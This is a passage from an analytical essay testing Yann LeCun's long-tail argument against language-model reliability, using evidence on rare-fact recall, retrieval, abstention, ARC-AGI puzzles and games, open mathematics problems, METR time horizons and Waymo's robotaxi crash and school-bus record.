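The paper also measured human accuracy to check whether the rare questions were simply harder. People who had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. This shows that the rare questions weren't confusing, but not that their answers are equally easy to remember, since without the text most people would also know more about Dante than about an obscure poet.

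For a better test, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model, then trained it again without any of the relevant documents for a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the text. Accuracy dropped significantly on questions that originally had many relevant documents. The questions were the same both times, so their difficulty can't explain the drop. Some of it may have come from the shorter training, and a third model trained without a random 30% of the text would have shown how much. Accuracy hardly changed on questions with few relevant documents, because the first model had also done badly on them.

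They also estimated how much scaling up it would take to answer the rare questions accurately, which bears on Premise 3. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of model size. If that trend continued, BLOOM would need more than 10^18 parameters to match human accuracy, over five million times as many as it has. More web text wouldn't help much either, because different collections tend to cover the same facts. Across five collections, the rank correlations between the counts of relevant documents ranged from 0.87 to 0.97.

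### Rare-fact tests in 2025 and 2026

Models have since become much better at recalling obscure facts without needing 10^18 parameters. Storing that many, at one byte each, would fill a million one-terabyte drives. The newer tests use different questions, so they don't directly refute the extrapolation, but they suggest it was a poor guide to what developers could achieve.

OpenAI released one such test, SimpleQA, in 2024. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) is a corrected and shortened version with 1,000 questions, such as one asking for the date of birth of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim. Without a search tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 55% right and GPT-5 got 51%. Both models nearly always answered, so each was wrong on about 44% of the questions.

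The researchers deliberately favoured questions that leading models got wrong, so these scores aren't failure rates on obscure questions in general. For *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), team members also wrote over 100 questions about their own niche subjects, such as how many goals Jihai Sun scored in the Premier League, and filtered them less strictly for difficulty. Gemini 3 Pro Preview got 90% right in a single run, and DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 68%.

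Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a larger test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. A program writes the questions from authoritative sources, and models must answer from memory. The instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. The net score is

100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

so a wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns, and declining costs nothing. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero at launch. A model that declined every question would have come fourth.

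The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* then reported a new record of 13, and later models went much higher. Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the test, listed these leaders:

| Date | Highest accuracy | Highest net score |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 39% (Grok 4 and GPT-5) | 5 (Claude 4.1 Opus) |
| April 2026 | 57% (GPT-5.5) | 33 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) |
| September 2026 | 67% (Claude Fable 5.1) | 44 (GPT-6 Astra) |

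In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. On the new set, according to its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, at 54. Across 86 models, scores on the published questions were almost the same as on the private ones, so models don't seem to do well just because they have seen the published questions.

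The best accuracy on the original questions therefore rose by 28 percentage points in less than a year. This counts against a strong form of Premise 3 for facts, although even the best model answers only about two thirds of the questions correctly from memory. The test doesn't count how many training documents mention each fact, so it can't show whether newer models learn a fact from fewer mentions or were trained on more mentions of it.

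### Looking the answer up

LeCun objects to fine-tuning because experts have to write answers to an endless supply of rare questions. But for many questions, someone has already written the answer down, and a model with a search tool only has to find it, which researchers call retrieval.

Kandpal and colleagues tested retrieval in two ways. They first gave models the Wikipedia passage containing the answer. Accuracy rose sharply, especially for rare facts, and the usual pattern reversed, with models doing best on questions with the fewest relevant documents. They then used an ordinary keyword search to choose three paragraphs for each question. This also helped most with rare facts, even though the search was somewhat worse at finding the right passage for them. Haas and colleagues report that models with tools are nearly perfect on SimpleQA Verified.

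However, every question in the original SimpleQA had at least two web pages supporting its answer, so the test contains only facts that somebody has put online. If a hotel guest asks which rooms have a bath long enough for a tall person, the web won't help. Someone would have to measure the baths, and the hotel would have to give the system its records.

Retrieval doesn't contradict Premise 3 as worded, because the premise concerns more data, larger models and more fine-tuning. LeCun could also say that a model with a search tool isn't a pure LLM. But a search tool is an inexpensive and common addition, and it solves much of the problem of rare facts without a world model.

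### Declining to answer

A system that can't find an answer can report that it has none. For arbitrary facts, this also avoids the wrong answers that the theorem on facts seen once predicts for a model that has to guess.

In 2025, most models were bad at withholding wrong answers, even when told not to guess. Jackson and colleagues define the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to get fully right. The rest are partly right answers and refusals. GPT-5 had a rate of 81% and was wrong on about half of all questions. On the October 2026 version of the test, Gemini 4 Carbon has a rate of 11% and Gemini 4 Argon 4%.

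By the company's figures, Claude Fable 5.1 gets 68% of the new questions right and 22% wrong, while Gemini 4 Carbon gets about 59% right and 5% wrong. Which is better depends on the harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does k times as much harm as a right one does good, the two models are equally useful when

68 − 22k = 59 − 5k

which gives k ≈ 0.5. Carbon is the better choice whenever a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right one does good. For a guest asking about a food allergy, k would be far higher than that.

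A low hallucination rate isn't enough, though. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model that small stores few facts, and it presumably reached 1% by declining to answer nearly every question it would otherwise have gotten wrong.

Models in general may not be improving as much as the record holders. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested whether models with retrieved documents decline to answer when they should. Newer models were not significantly better at this across the 27 tested. Among the 20 whose sizes were known, larger models gave more correct answers but were not significantly better at declining. With so few models, the test could easily miss a modest improvement. Retrieved documents may also make declining harder, since a document can be on the right subject without containing the answer.

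Facts that have changed are a different problem. *AbstentionBench* (2025) includes questions whose correct answer has changed since the model's training data ended, and treats them as unanswerable. If the hotel has moved breakfast from seven to eight, the system may have seen the old time thousands of times and not decline to answer. The question would seem easy if difficulty were judged by the number of relevant training documents.

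### Pictures of rare things

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted training examples for models that connect images with text. The best known of these models, CLIP, can label a photograph by choosing from a list of names, without extra training on that list. This is called "zero-shot" recognition, but CLIP may have seen thousands of captioned pictures of the same kind of object during its original training.

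The researchers took 4,029 concepts from 27 tests and searched for them in training sets of 3 million to 400 million captioned images. They counted an image only if the caption mentioned the concept and an image-tagging program also found it in the image, because captions are often poor. In one dataset, 36% of captions had no concept in common with their images.

Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count. These are the average accuracies of one network design trained on three datasets:

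| Training images | No pictures found | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 4% | 12% | 17% | 27% | 39% |
| 12 million | 16% | 26% | 32% | 46% | 57% |
| 400 million | 52% | 52% | 57% | 61% | 71% |

Udandarao and colleagues conclude that models need exponentially more pictures of a concept for each steady gain in accuracy. That seems right within each dataset, but the comparison between datasets is much less favourable to LeCun. For concepts with only 1 to 10 pictures, accuracy was 12% with the smallest dataset and 52% with the largest. The network trained on the largest dataset presumably learned something about rare concepts from pictures of other things, which a lookup table couldn't do.

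This comparison isn't exact. The datasets differ in quality as well as size. The columns also contain different concepts, because a concept with five pictures among 3 million probably has many more among 400 million. The researchers made the tagging program strict, so it missed some pictures, and some of the concepts with "no pictures found" were probably in the data.

Another possible explanation is that common concepts have more training images that happen to resemble the test images. To check this, the researchers removed the 50 million images most similar to the test images from a set of 200 million training images, using a method developed by Mayilvahanan and colleagues. Accuracy fell substantially but still rose with the frequency of the concept. So CLIP's success on these tests depends partly on training images that resemble the test images, as Premise 2 predicts, but resemblance doesn't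 explain the whole effect of frequency. Removing a quarter of the data would probably have reduced accuracy somewhat anyway. Udandarao and colleagues also cite a study by Fang and colleagues, which found that CLIP's robustness on unfamiliar kinds of images comes mainly from diverse training data.

Removing similar images doesn't control for difficulty. The researchers built a new test, *Let It Wag!*, from 290 of the rarest concepts, including the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. A CLIP model trained on 400 million images got 73% on ImageNet but 47% on the new test. The best of the 40 models got 83% on ImageNet and 72% on the new test, and the gap tended to narrow as models got larger. Many of the rare concepts are animal species or aircraft models that look much like their relatives, so some of the gap may exist because they are harder to tell apart.

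The test also requires the right name, which people have to learn too. Someone who has never heard of a wormsnake can still see that it's a snake and keep away from it.

### Answers that can be worked out

How well a model recalls rare facts is little evidence of how it would handle a rare situation, because a person can often reason through a rare situation but nobody can deduce a fact such as an artist's birthday. For example, a hotel clerk who has never had to keep insulin cold in a power cut can think of using a cool box and some ice from the bar, and of keeping the insulin from touching the ice.

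In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven simple tasks, most of which have a fixed rule that determines the answer. One task was to decode a message in which every letter had moved 13 places along the alphabet. This cipher is over 100 times more common on the internet than one with a shift of 12, although decoding takes the same steps.

GPT-4 correctly decoded the sentence "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" with a shift of 13. With a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". It also correctly multiplied a number by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the answer wrong when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

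GPT-4 was also more accurate when the answer was a likely sequence of words. It decoded 51% of messages with likely answers and 13% of those with unlikely ones. When it had to reverse a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%. Both versions of each task follow the same rule, so these comparisons control for difficulty better than document counts do. They support Premise 2 even where the model has every fact it needs.

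A reasoning model did much better. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on a preview version of OpenAI's o1, which was trained with reinforcement learning to write out its reasoning before answering. On the original tasks, o1 was about as accurate on rare versions as on common ones. For example, it scored 100% at forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% at forming them from the second letters, although it used far more tokens on the second-letter version.

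The gap came back on harder tasks. When all the words in a list began with "i", o1 was better at putting them in alphabetical order than in reverse order. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. A test on which a model gets nearly everything right can therefore hide an effect of rarity that would appear on harder problems.

The o1 preview dates from 2024, so these percentages describe an old model. McCoy and colleagues also suggest a simple remedy, letting the model run computer code, since a program can move letters 12 places as easily as 13. This wouldn't help the hotel clerk, whose problem has no rule for a program to follow.

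### How unusual are the questions people ask?

None of these tests uses a representative sample of what people ask chatbots, so none of them supports or refutes LeCun's guess that fine-tuning covers 80% of questions. Natural Questions, one of two question sets used by Kandpal and colleagues, comes closest because it consists of real Google searches. But they discarded any question for which they found no relevant documents, because they suspected a program error, so their results can't show what share of searches concerned something missing from the training data. The other set, TriviaQA, mostly asks about facts with 100 to 100,000 relevant documents, but trivia writers usually choose facts that somebody might know.

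Public collections of real chatbot conversations, such as WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, offer a better way to check. A researcher could sort the prompts by date and count how many closely match an earlier one. The result would depend heavily on what counts as close. A request for a birthday poem about an aunt who keeps bees is new if the match has to be word for word, but not if any request for a birthday poem counts. A researcher could probably get 80%, or almost any other figure, by choosing the threshold.

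It would be more useful to fix a threshold and compare how often the model fails on prompts with and without a close match. If the failure rates are similar, it hardly matters how many prompts are new. The comparison would still miss some of the tail, because people stop asking a chatbot for things it does badly.

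## Tests made of tasks the models have not seen

It's hard to tell how unusual a typical chatbot question is, but a test designer can write a question that is certainly new and keep it off the internet. If models reliably solve such questions, that is strong evidence against Premise 2, the claim that a network is reliable only on its training cases and cases like them. The best-known tests of this kind are the ARC-AGI puzzles, which François Chollet started in 2019. On each of the last two versions, the best score has risen from 3% or less to above 90%.

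### How the puzzles work

Each puzzle in the first two versions typically has three pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and gets two attempts to apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only ideas that children pick up by about the age of four, such as counting and the persistence of objects, and no language or factual knowledge.

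*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the solver has to colour shapes using a key. In a simplified version, the key contains a red rectangle with one hole, a blue one with two and a green one with three. The rest of the grid contains irregular grey shapes. The solver has to give each grey shape the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes, so a lopsided ring becomes red and a figure of eight becomes blue.

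The solver has to notice that the rectangles are a key and that only the number of holes matters, then count the holes in each shape. If the rectangle with one hole is yellow in the test grid, a solver who has learned "one hole means red" will get it wrong. Chollet and his co-authors found that the models of the time had great difficulty with symbols defined within the task like this.

The puzzle designers tested candidate puzzles on 407 members of the public and kept only those that at least two people solved. They treated one of two puzzles as redundant if a single program would probably have solved both. Their statement that people can solve 100% of the puzzles means that at least two people solved each one. Across all attempts, people got about two thirds right.

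Two sets of 120 puzzles are secret. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, uses one, the semi-private set, to test commercial models, so those puzzles pass through the companies' servers and could leak. It uses the other, the fully private set, for a contest in which programs run offline. The first version of the test used the same 100 secret puzzles in four competitions. Contestants received about 10,000 scores on them, so they could gradually tune their programs to puzzles they had never seen.

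Contestants can still solve secret puzzles by brute force, which here means trying huge numbers of short programs until one fits the examples. In 2020, contestants together solved 49% of the first version's secret puzzles, mostly this way. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), most puzzles in that version needed only one or two reasoning steps. The second version combines several rules in a puzzle, which makes it a better test of compositional generalisation.

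### Games without instructions

The third version, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), replaces the puzzles with small computer games. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to find out by trying things. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

There are 135 games, of which 25 are public. The designers deliberately made the 110 secret games unlike the public ones, with little overlap in how they work. This makes the third version a stricter test of Premise 2 than the second, where the public and secret puzzles were similar.

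The score depends on how many moves the player needs. If a typical successful human player finishes a level in h moves and the model takes a moves, the model's score for the level is

(h / a)²

up to a cap. Taking twice as many moves as the person earns 25%, and taking ten times as many would earn 1%. Later levels count for more. A model that scores 30% has therefore not necessarily finished 30% of the games.

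### The record so far

In May 2025, OpenAI's o3 tied for the best score on the second version, 3.0%, which Chollet and colleagues considered too low to be meaningful. By December, ARC Prize had verified a score of 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5. According to Alberto's newsletter post *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored above 90% in July 2026. ARC Prize lists a score of 90.4% for Claude Opus 5 (*Claude Opus 5*, 2026).

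Scores on the third version rose even faster. When it was released in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% the same month. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on how ARC Prize ran the test.

Contest entries remain far behind. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (November 2026) reports a score of 16.53 on the contest's secret games, where a program must finish within nine hours without internet access.

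### Why Astra has two scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses, the software that shows the model the game and passes on its moves. A game can take hundreds of moves, so the model needs a way to remember what it has learned.

Under the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes and loses the rest of its reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own memory features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compress the record when it gets too long.

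ARC Prize tested Astra at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works through before answering:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With its memory intact, Astra did almost equally well at every reasoning-effort setting. It scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort under the adapter than at maximum effort under the standard harness, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Much of its shortfall under the standard harness was therefore probably due to forgetting rather than to an inability to work out unfamiliar rules.

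OpenAI's memory features are for general use. Chollet accepts settings that weren't developed for the test and are available to all customers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The adapter would be unfair if OpenAI had designed it for these games, and ARC Prize has good reason to worry about that. In one test, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

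The standard score is better for comparing companies and measuring progress since Sol's 7.8%. For Premise 2, the 99.9% score matters more, because the question is whether a trained network can handle the secret games at all, and Astra faced the same games both times. In a run with the adapter, Astra also used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 a game, while human testers cost about $13 a game before bonuses.

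OpenAI had already published a similar comparison for Sol. The Decoder reports a score of 38.3% with the memory features, compared with 7.8% in the official test. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI describes a threefold increase, but 38.3 is nearly five times 7.8, so the two figures may come from different sets of games.

### Problems that nobody had solved

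Nobody knows the answer to an open problem in mathematics, so a model can't have memorised the proof during training. A secret puzzle, by contrast, has an answer that its designer knows.

FrontierMath is a collection of difficult mathematics problems with known answers from the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI reported that models solved less than 2% of the problems at its launch. OpenAI now reports a score of 98% for Astra on Tier 4, the hardest part. But Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI funded the creation of these problems, which is another reason to look at unsolved problems.

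In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AIs on 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. Bloom runs a website that catalogues such problems, and he chose ones whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model had to prove or disprove the conjectures in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It had one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%.

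More solutions followed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), as updated on 29 October, lists 17 of the 68 as solved, with or without AI. Many of these solutions were among the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month. The list doesn't show how many attempts failed, so only the run with a fixed budget gives a success rate.

These proofs are strong evidence against the idea that an LLM is a giant lookup table. They are much weaker evidence against Premise 2, which concerns reliability, because a system that solves two of 68 problems isn't reliable on such problems. Astra's score on the ARC games challenges the premise more seriously because Astra did well on nearly all of them.

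### Where the gains came from

Reinforcement learning is probably one cause. The small controlled studies found that it can teach a model to combine skills, and developers can run it on millions of problems whose answers a computer can check. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports that even recent language models do poorly on the first version of the puzzles if they can't reason at length before answering.

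The paper also argues that today's reasoning models can automate a domain only if they already know enough about it and its answers can be checked exactly. This resembles Premise 2, but applies to whole domains instead of individual cases. The hotel clerk's problem with the insulin would probably meet the first condition but not the second.

Test-time search is another cause. In late 2024, a preview of o3 scored 76% on the first version at an estimated $200 a puzzle, and 88% at an estimated $20,000. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a search can work. The system proposes a program that might solve the puzzle, tests it on the example pairs, uses the errors to improve it, and repeats until the program fits every pair. A system of this kind from the company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on the second version from 31% to 54%, and the cost from $0.81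 to $31 a puzzle.

Some systems go further and retrain the network on each new puzzle. CompressARC, a tiny network, starts from random values and trains only on the puzzle at hand, yet it solves 20% of the first version's evaluation puzzles. It has no store of earlier cases to draw on, so some of the puzzles can be solved without one.

The third explanation, practice on similar puzzles, is much more favorable to LeCun's argument. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions with a program and train on the reasoning that worked. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper says this can produce millions of puzzles, enough to cover the space so densely that a secret puzzle is no longer very new.

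ARC Prize believes something like this happened with the first two versions, deliberately or not. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt used numbers and didn't mention ARC or colours. In its reasoning, the model still called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours those numbers stand for in ARC puzzles. It had evidently seen a lot of ARC material, but Chollet and colleagues can't tell how much this helped.

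If practice explains the scores, they don't refute Premise 2, because the test cases were similar to training cases. But Premise 3 is then doubtful for this kind of task, because developers covered the tail at a cost they were willing to pay. They could because a computer can generate new puzzles and check the answers, whereas realistic hotel guests or road accidents are harder to generate.

ARC-AGI-3 should be harder to practise for, since its secret games differ from the public ones. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public and could have trained it on similar games. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move,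 but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Two games are not much evidence, but these results are what one would expect if part of the gain on ARC-AGI-3 came from practice.

Researchers used to look for this weakness by altering familiar problems. GSM-Symbolic, a test from 2024, changed the names and numbers in school word problems, and the models of the time became less accurate, especially when the problem contained an irrelevant detail. The failures on combined skills in OMEGA date from 2025. Those results come from models several generations old, so they are weak evidence about a model that can prove an open conjecture.

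### Is it still a language model?

LeCun can reply that none of this concerns his argument, because he told Manyika that an LLM with search is no longer a pure LLM. The history of the first version of ARC supports him. Developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, while the best scores stayed around 34%. Scores rose when systems began to adapt to each puzzle at test time.

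This reply works best for systems like Poetiq's, where software outside the model organises the search. It works less well for Astra, because ARC Prize's adapter gives Astra a better memory but no separate network to score its candidate moves, and Astra got 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to none. OpenAI doesn't publish everything that happens inside its service, so some search could be hidden there.

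Search without a good network also has limited success. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a program that searches for rules without a neural network. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles in the second version at $0.000035 a puzzle, which is impressive for the price but far below 90%.

The stronger objection to LeCun's reply is that Premise 2 is about trained networks, and Astra is still one even if it is no longer a "pure LLM". OpenAI credits Astra's abilities partly to work on pretraining and reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning counts as a kind of fine-tuning under Premise 3, more training did produce abilities that LeCun expected only from a very different design. If it doesn't, the premise is harder to refute but less interesting, because developers have used reinforcement learning for years.

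LeCun was right that planning matters, though. ARC Prize found that Astra wrote compact notes on where the objects were, how they interacted and what to do next. One plan reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". When ARC Prize let it run code in a maze game, Astra wrote programs to model the moving guards and check its predictions against what happened. This is planning with a model of the environment, much as LeCun recommends, except that a language model built the environment model while playing.

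### From new tasks to reliable systems

High scores on new tasks don't show that a system is reliable enough to answer the long-tail argument. Suppose a model played all 55 semi-private games perfectly. If those games were a random sample from a larger population, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate in that population would still be about 5%. Showing with the same confidence that it fails less than once in 10,000 games would take about 30,000 games without a failure. ARC Prize made 135 games, and had to set up a game studio to do it.

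These games are also more orderly than most rare situations. ARC Prize says they have fixed rules and closed-ended goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world. Players learn by trying things, but a driver who meets a loose horse can't experiment to see what it does.

The length of task a model can handle depends heavily on the success rate required. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task a model can complete with a given probability. This length, called the model's time horizon, is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% success. At 80% success, the horizon falls to 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI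 Timelines* (2026).

This gap doesn't fit LeCun's arithmetic about compounding errors. If the model failed at a constant rate per minute of work, a 50% horizon of 16 hours would imply an 80% horizon of about 5 hours and 9 minutes. The actual 80% horizon is shorter, so the model fails more of the medium-length tasks than a constant rate would predict. It may fail some tasks for reasons other than their length, which is closer to the long-tail argument.

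Even 80% is far too low a standard for that argument. METR's method assumes that the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time a task doubles in length. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% raises the odds from 1 to 4 and shortens the horizon by a factor of about 5.2. A 99% success rate means odds of 99, or about 4^3.3. The 99% horizon would therefore be shorter than the 50% horizon of 16 hours by a factor of 5.2^3.3, or roughly 230, which makes it around four minutes. This is a crude extrapolation from two points, and the 16-hour figure is a lower bound. If the 50% horizon were longer and the 80% horizon stayed the same, the 99% horizon would be even shorter.

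If a hotel's guests ask 200 unusual questions a day, a model with 80% accuracy on them would give 40 wrong answers, and one with 99% accuracy would give two. The hotel might accept two wrong answers a day, unless one of them could endanger a guest, such as a wrong answer about insulin.

Driving requires far more reliability. LeCun's target is less than one fatal accident every 200 million kilometres, or one every four million hours at 50 kilometres an hour. A system that fails one in five three-hour tasks fails about a quarter of a million times as often. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because most driving mistakes don't kill anyone, while METR counts every failed task. But a test with a few hundred tasks can't measure reliability anywhere near LeCun's target, however new the tasks are.

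## Self-driving cars on public roads

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, so they have met far more rare situations than any benchmark contains. Driving also offers a clear standard for Premise 3, the claim that more training can't make the remaining failures acceptably rare at a feasible cost. The robotaxis' crash rate can be compared with that of human drivers on the same streets, many of whose crashes the police record. But fatal crashes are so rare that even this distance is barely enough to compare how often they happen.

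### How many miles a safety claim needs

Suppose a fleet has fatal crashes at a constant rate of λ per mile. The probability that it drives n miles without one is e^(−λn). The highest rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

λ = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this rule to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They used an American traffic death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show that its death rate was no higher, a driverless fleet would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10^(−8)) miles, or about 275 million, without a death.

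Waymo's total of 271.3 million miles is almost exactly that. However, the rule allows no fatal crashes, not even ones that other drivers cause. With no fatal crashes over that distance, the upper limit would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, and a single one would raise it to 1.7. Demonstrating LeCun's target of less than one fatal accident every 200 million kilometres would require 600 million kilometres (about 370 million miles) without one.

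Estimating the death rate to within 20% requires observing about (1.96/0.2)², or 96, deaths, which at the human rate would occur over 8.8 billion miles. Waymo's cars were driving 2 million miles a week in 2025, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). At that pace, driving 8.8 billion miles would take 85 years.

All these calculations assume that the rate stays constant, but Waymo keeps changing its software. Its total combines miles from many versions, and a new version can have a fault that the old ones didn't.

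### Waymo's crash record

Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to detect a difference in fatal crashes, and it doesn't report them separately. For less severe crashes, it compares its cars with people driving in the same areas:

| Outcome | Crashes expected from human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
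| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The intervals treat each Waymo count as a Poisson variable and the human benchmark as exact, so they leave out any error in the benchmark.

The benchmark comes from police reports in the counties where Waymo operates. It covers passenger vehicles on surface streets and is weighted toward the areas where Waymo drives most. Police reports miss an estimated 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo's researchers raised the human injury figure to account for them. Without that correction, the benchmark for human drivers would be about 700 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and Waymo's reduction would still be 74%.

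Waymo's own researchers developed these methods and published them in peer-reviewed papers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covers 56.7 million miles. The crash counts come from reports that Waymo must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator, and anyone can download the data. NPR notes that analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support Waymo's claim to be safer than human drivers.

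The human average includes people in old cars without modern safety equipment, but this explains little of the gap. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared Waymo's insurance claims over 25 million miles with those for recent car models. Waymo had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for bodily injury. The average also includes drunk and distracted drivers. Sober, attentive drivers would be harder to beat, but nobody has good enough mileage data to separate them out.

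Waymo's advantage has lasted as the service has grown. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues earlier found 85% fewer injury crashes over 7.14 million miles, up to October 2023. The total distance has grown 38-fold since then, and the reduction is now 82%, though the researchers have changed how they calculate the benchmark. If the cars had been safe only on a few streets they had driven often, the advantage should have shrunk much more.

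Waymo's largest gains are in familiar kinds of crash. Human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. The reduction was smaller for rear-end crashes, from 169 to 88, probably in part because a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind. The comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow.

There is much less public evidence about Tesla's safety. Most of the safety figures Tesla has published are for driver-assistance systems, with a person at the wheel who is supposed to take over when needed, so they measure the person and the software together. In 2025 it also had the descriptions of its robotaxi crashes withheld from NHTSA's public data as confidential business information. Without driverless mileage, crash severity and an account of each crash, outsiders can't assess Tesla's safety the way they can assess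 Waymo's. NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab a day after its launch in Austin, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). None of this shows that Tesla's cars are unsafe, but the company's claim that they are safer than human drivers remains hard to check.

### School buses

Stopped school buses are common on American streets, and drivers have to wait while the red lights flash. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped for a bus and then drove past it while children were getting on or off. Schools in Austin documented 19 violations, including one in which a pupil was still in the road.

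Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025 Waymo released software that used a new method to predict what other road users intend to do. While a car was waiting for a bus, the software sometimes calculated that the car was in the bus's way, so the car drove on. The new prediction method made the feature work badly around school buses, though neither the feature nor school buses were new.

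Waymo's monitoring detected the first such event on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October. By 17 November, all 3,067 cars had software that prioritized waiting for the bus, a single change meant to cover every stopped school bus.

The faulty release probably didn't cause all of the failures. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded cases since May, three months before the release.

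The violations continued after the fix. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, describes one from 12 January 2026 in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered no, and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

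In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the fix. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Schools were open for several months of that period, so later changes may have worked.

Waymo counted 12 citations for this fault between 25 September and 14 November, or roughly one per 1.2 million miles, based on how much the fleet was driving at the time. Most of those miles were nowhere near a stopped school bus, so judging the failure properly requires knowing how many stopped buses the cars met.

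### The power cut and the floods

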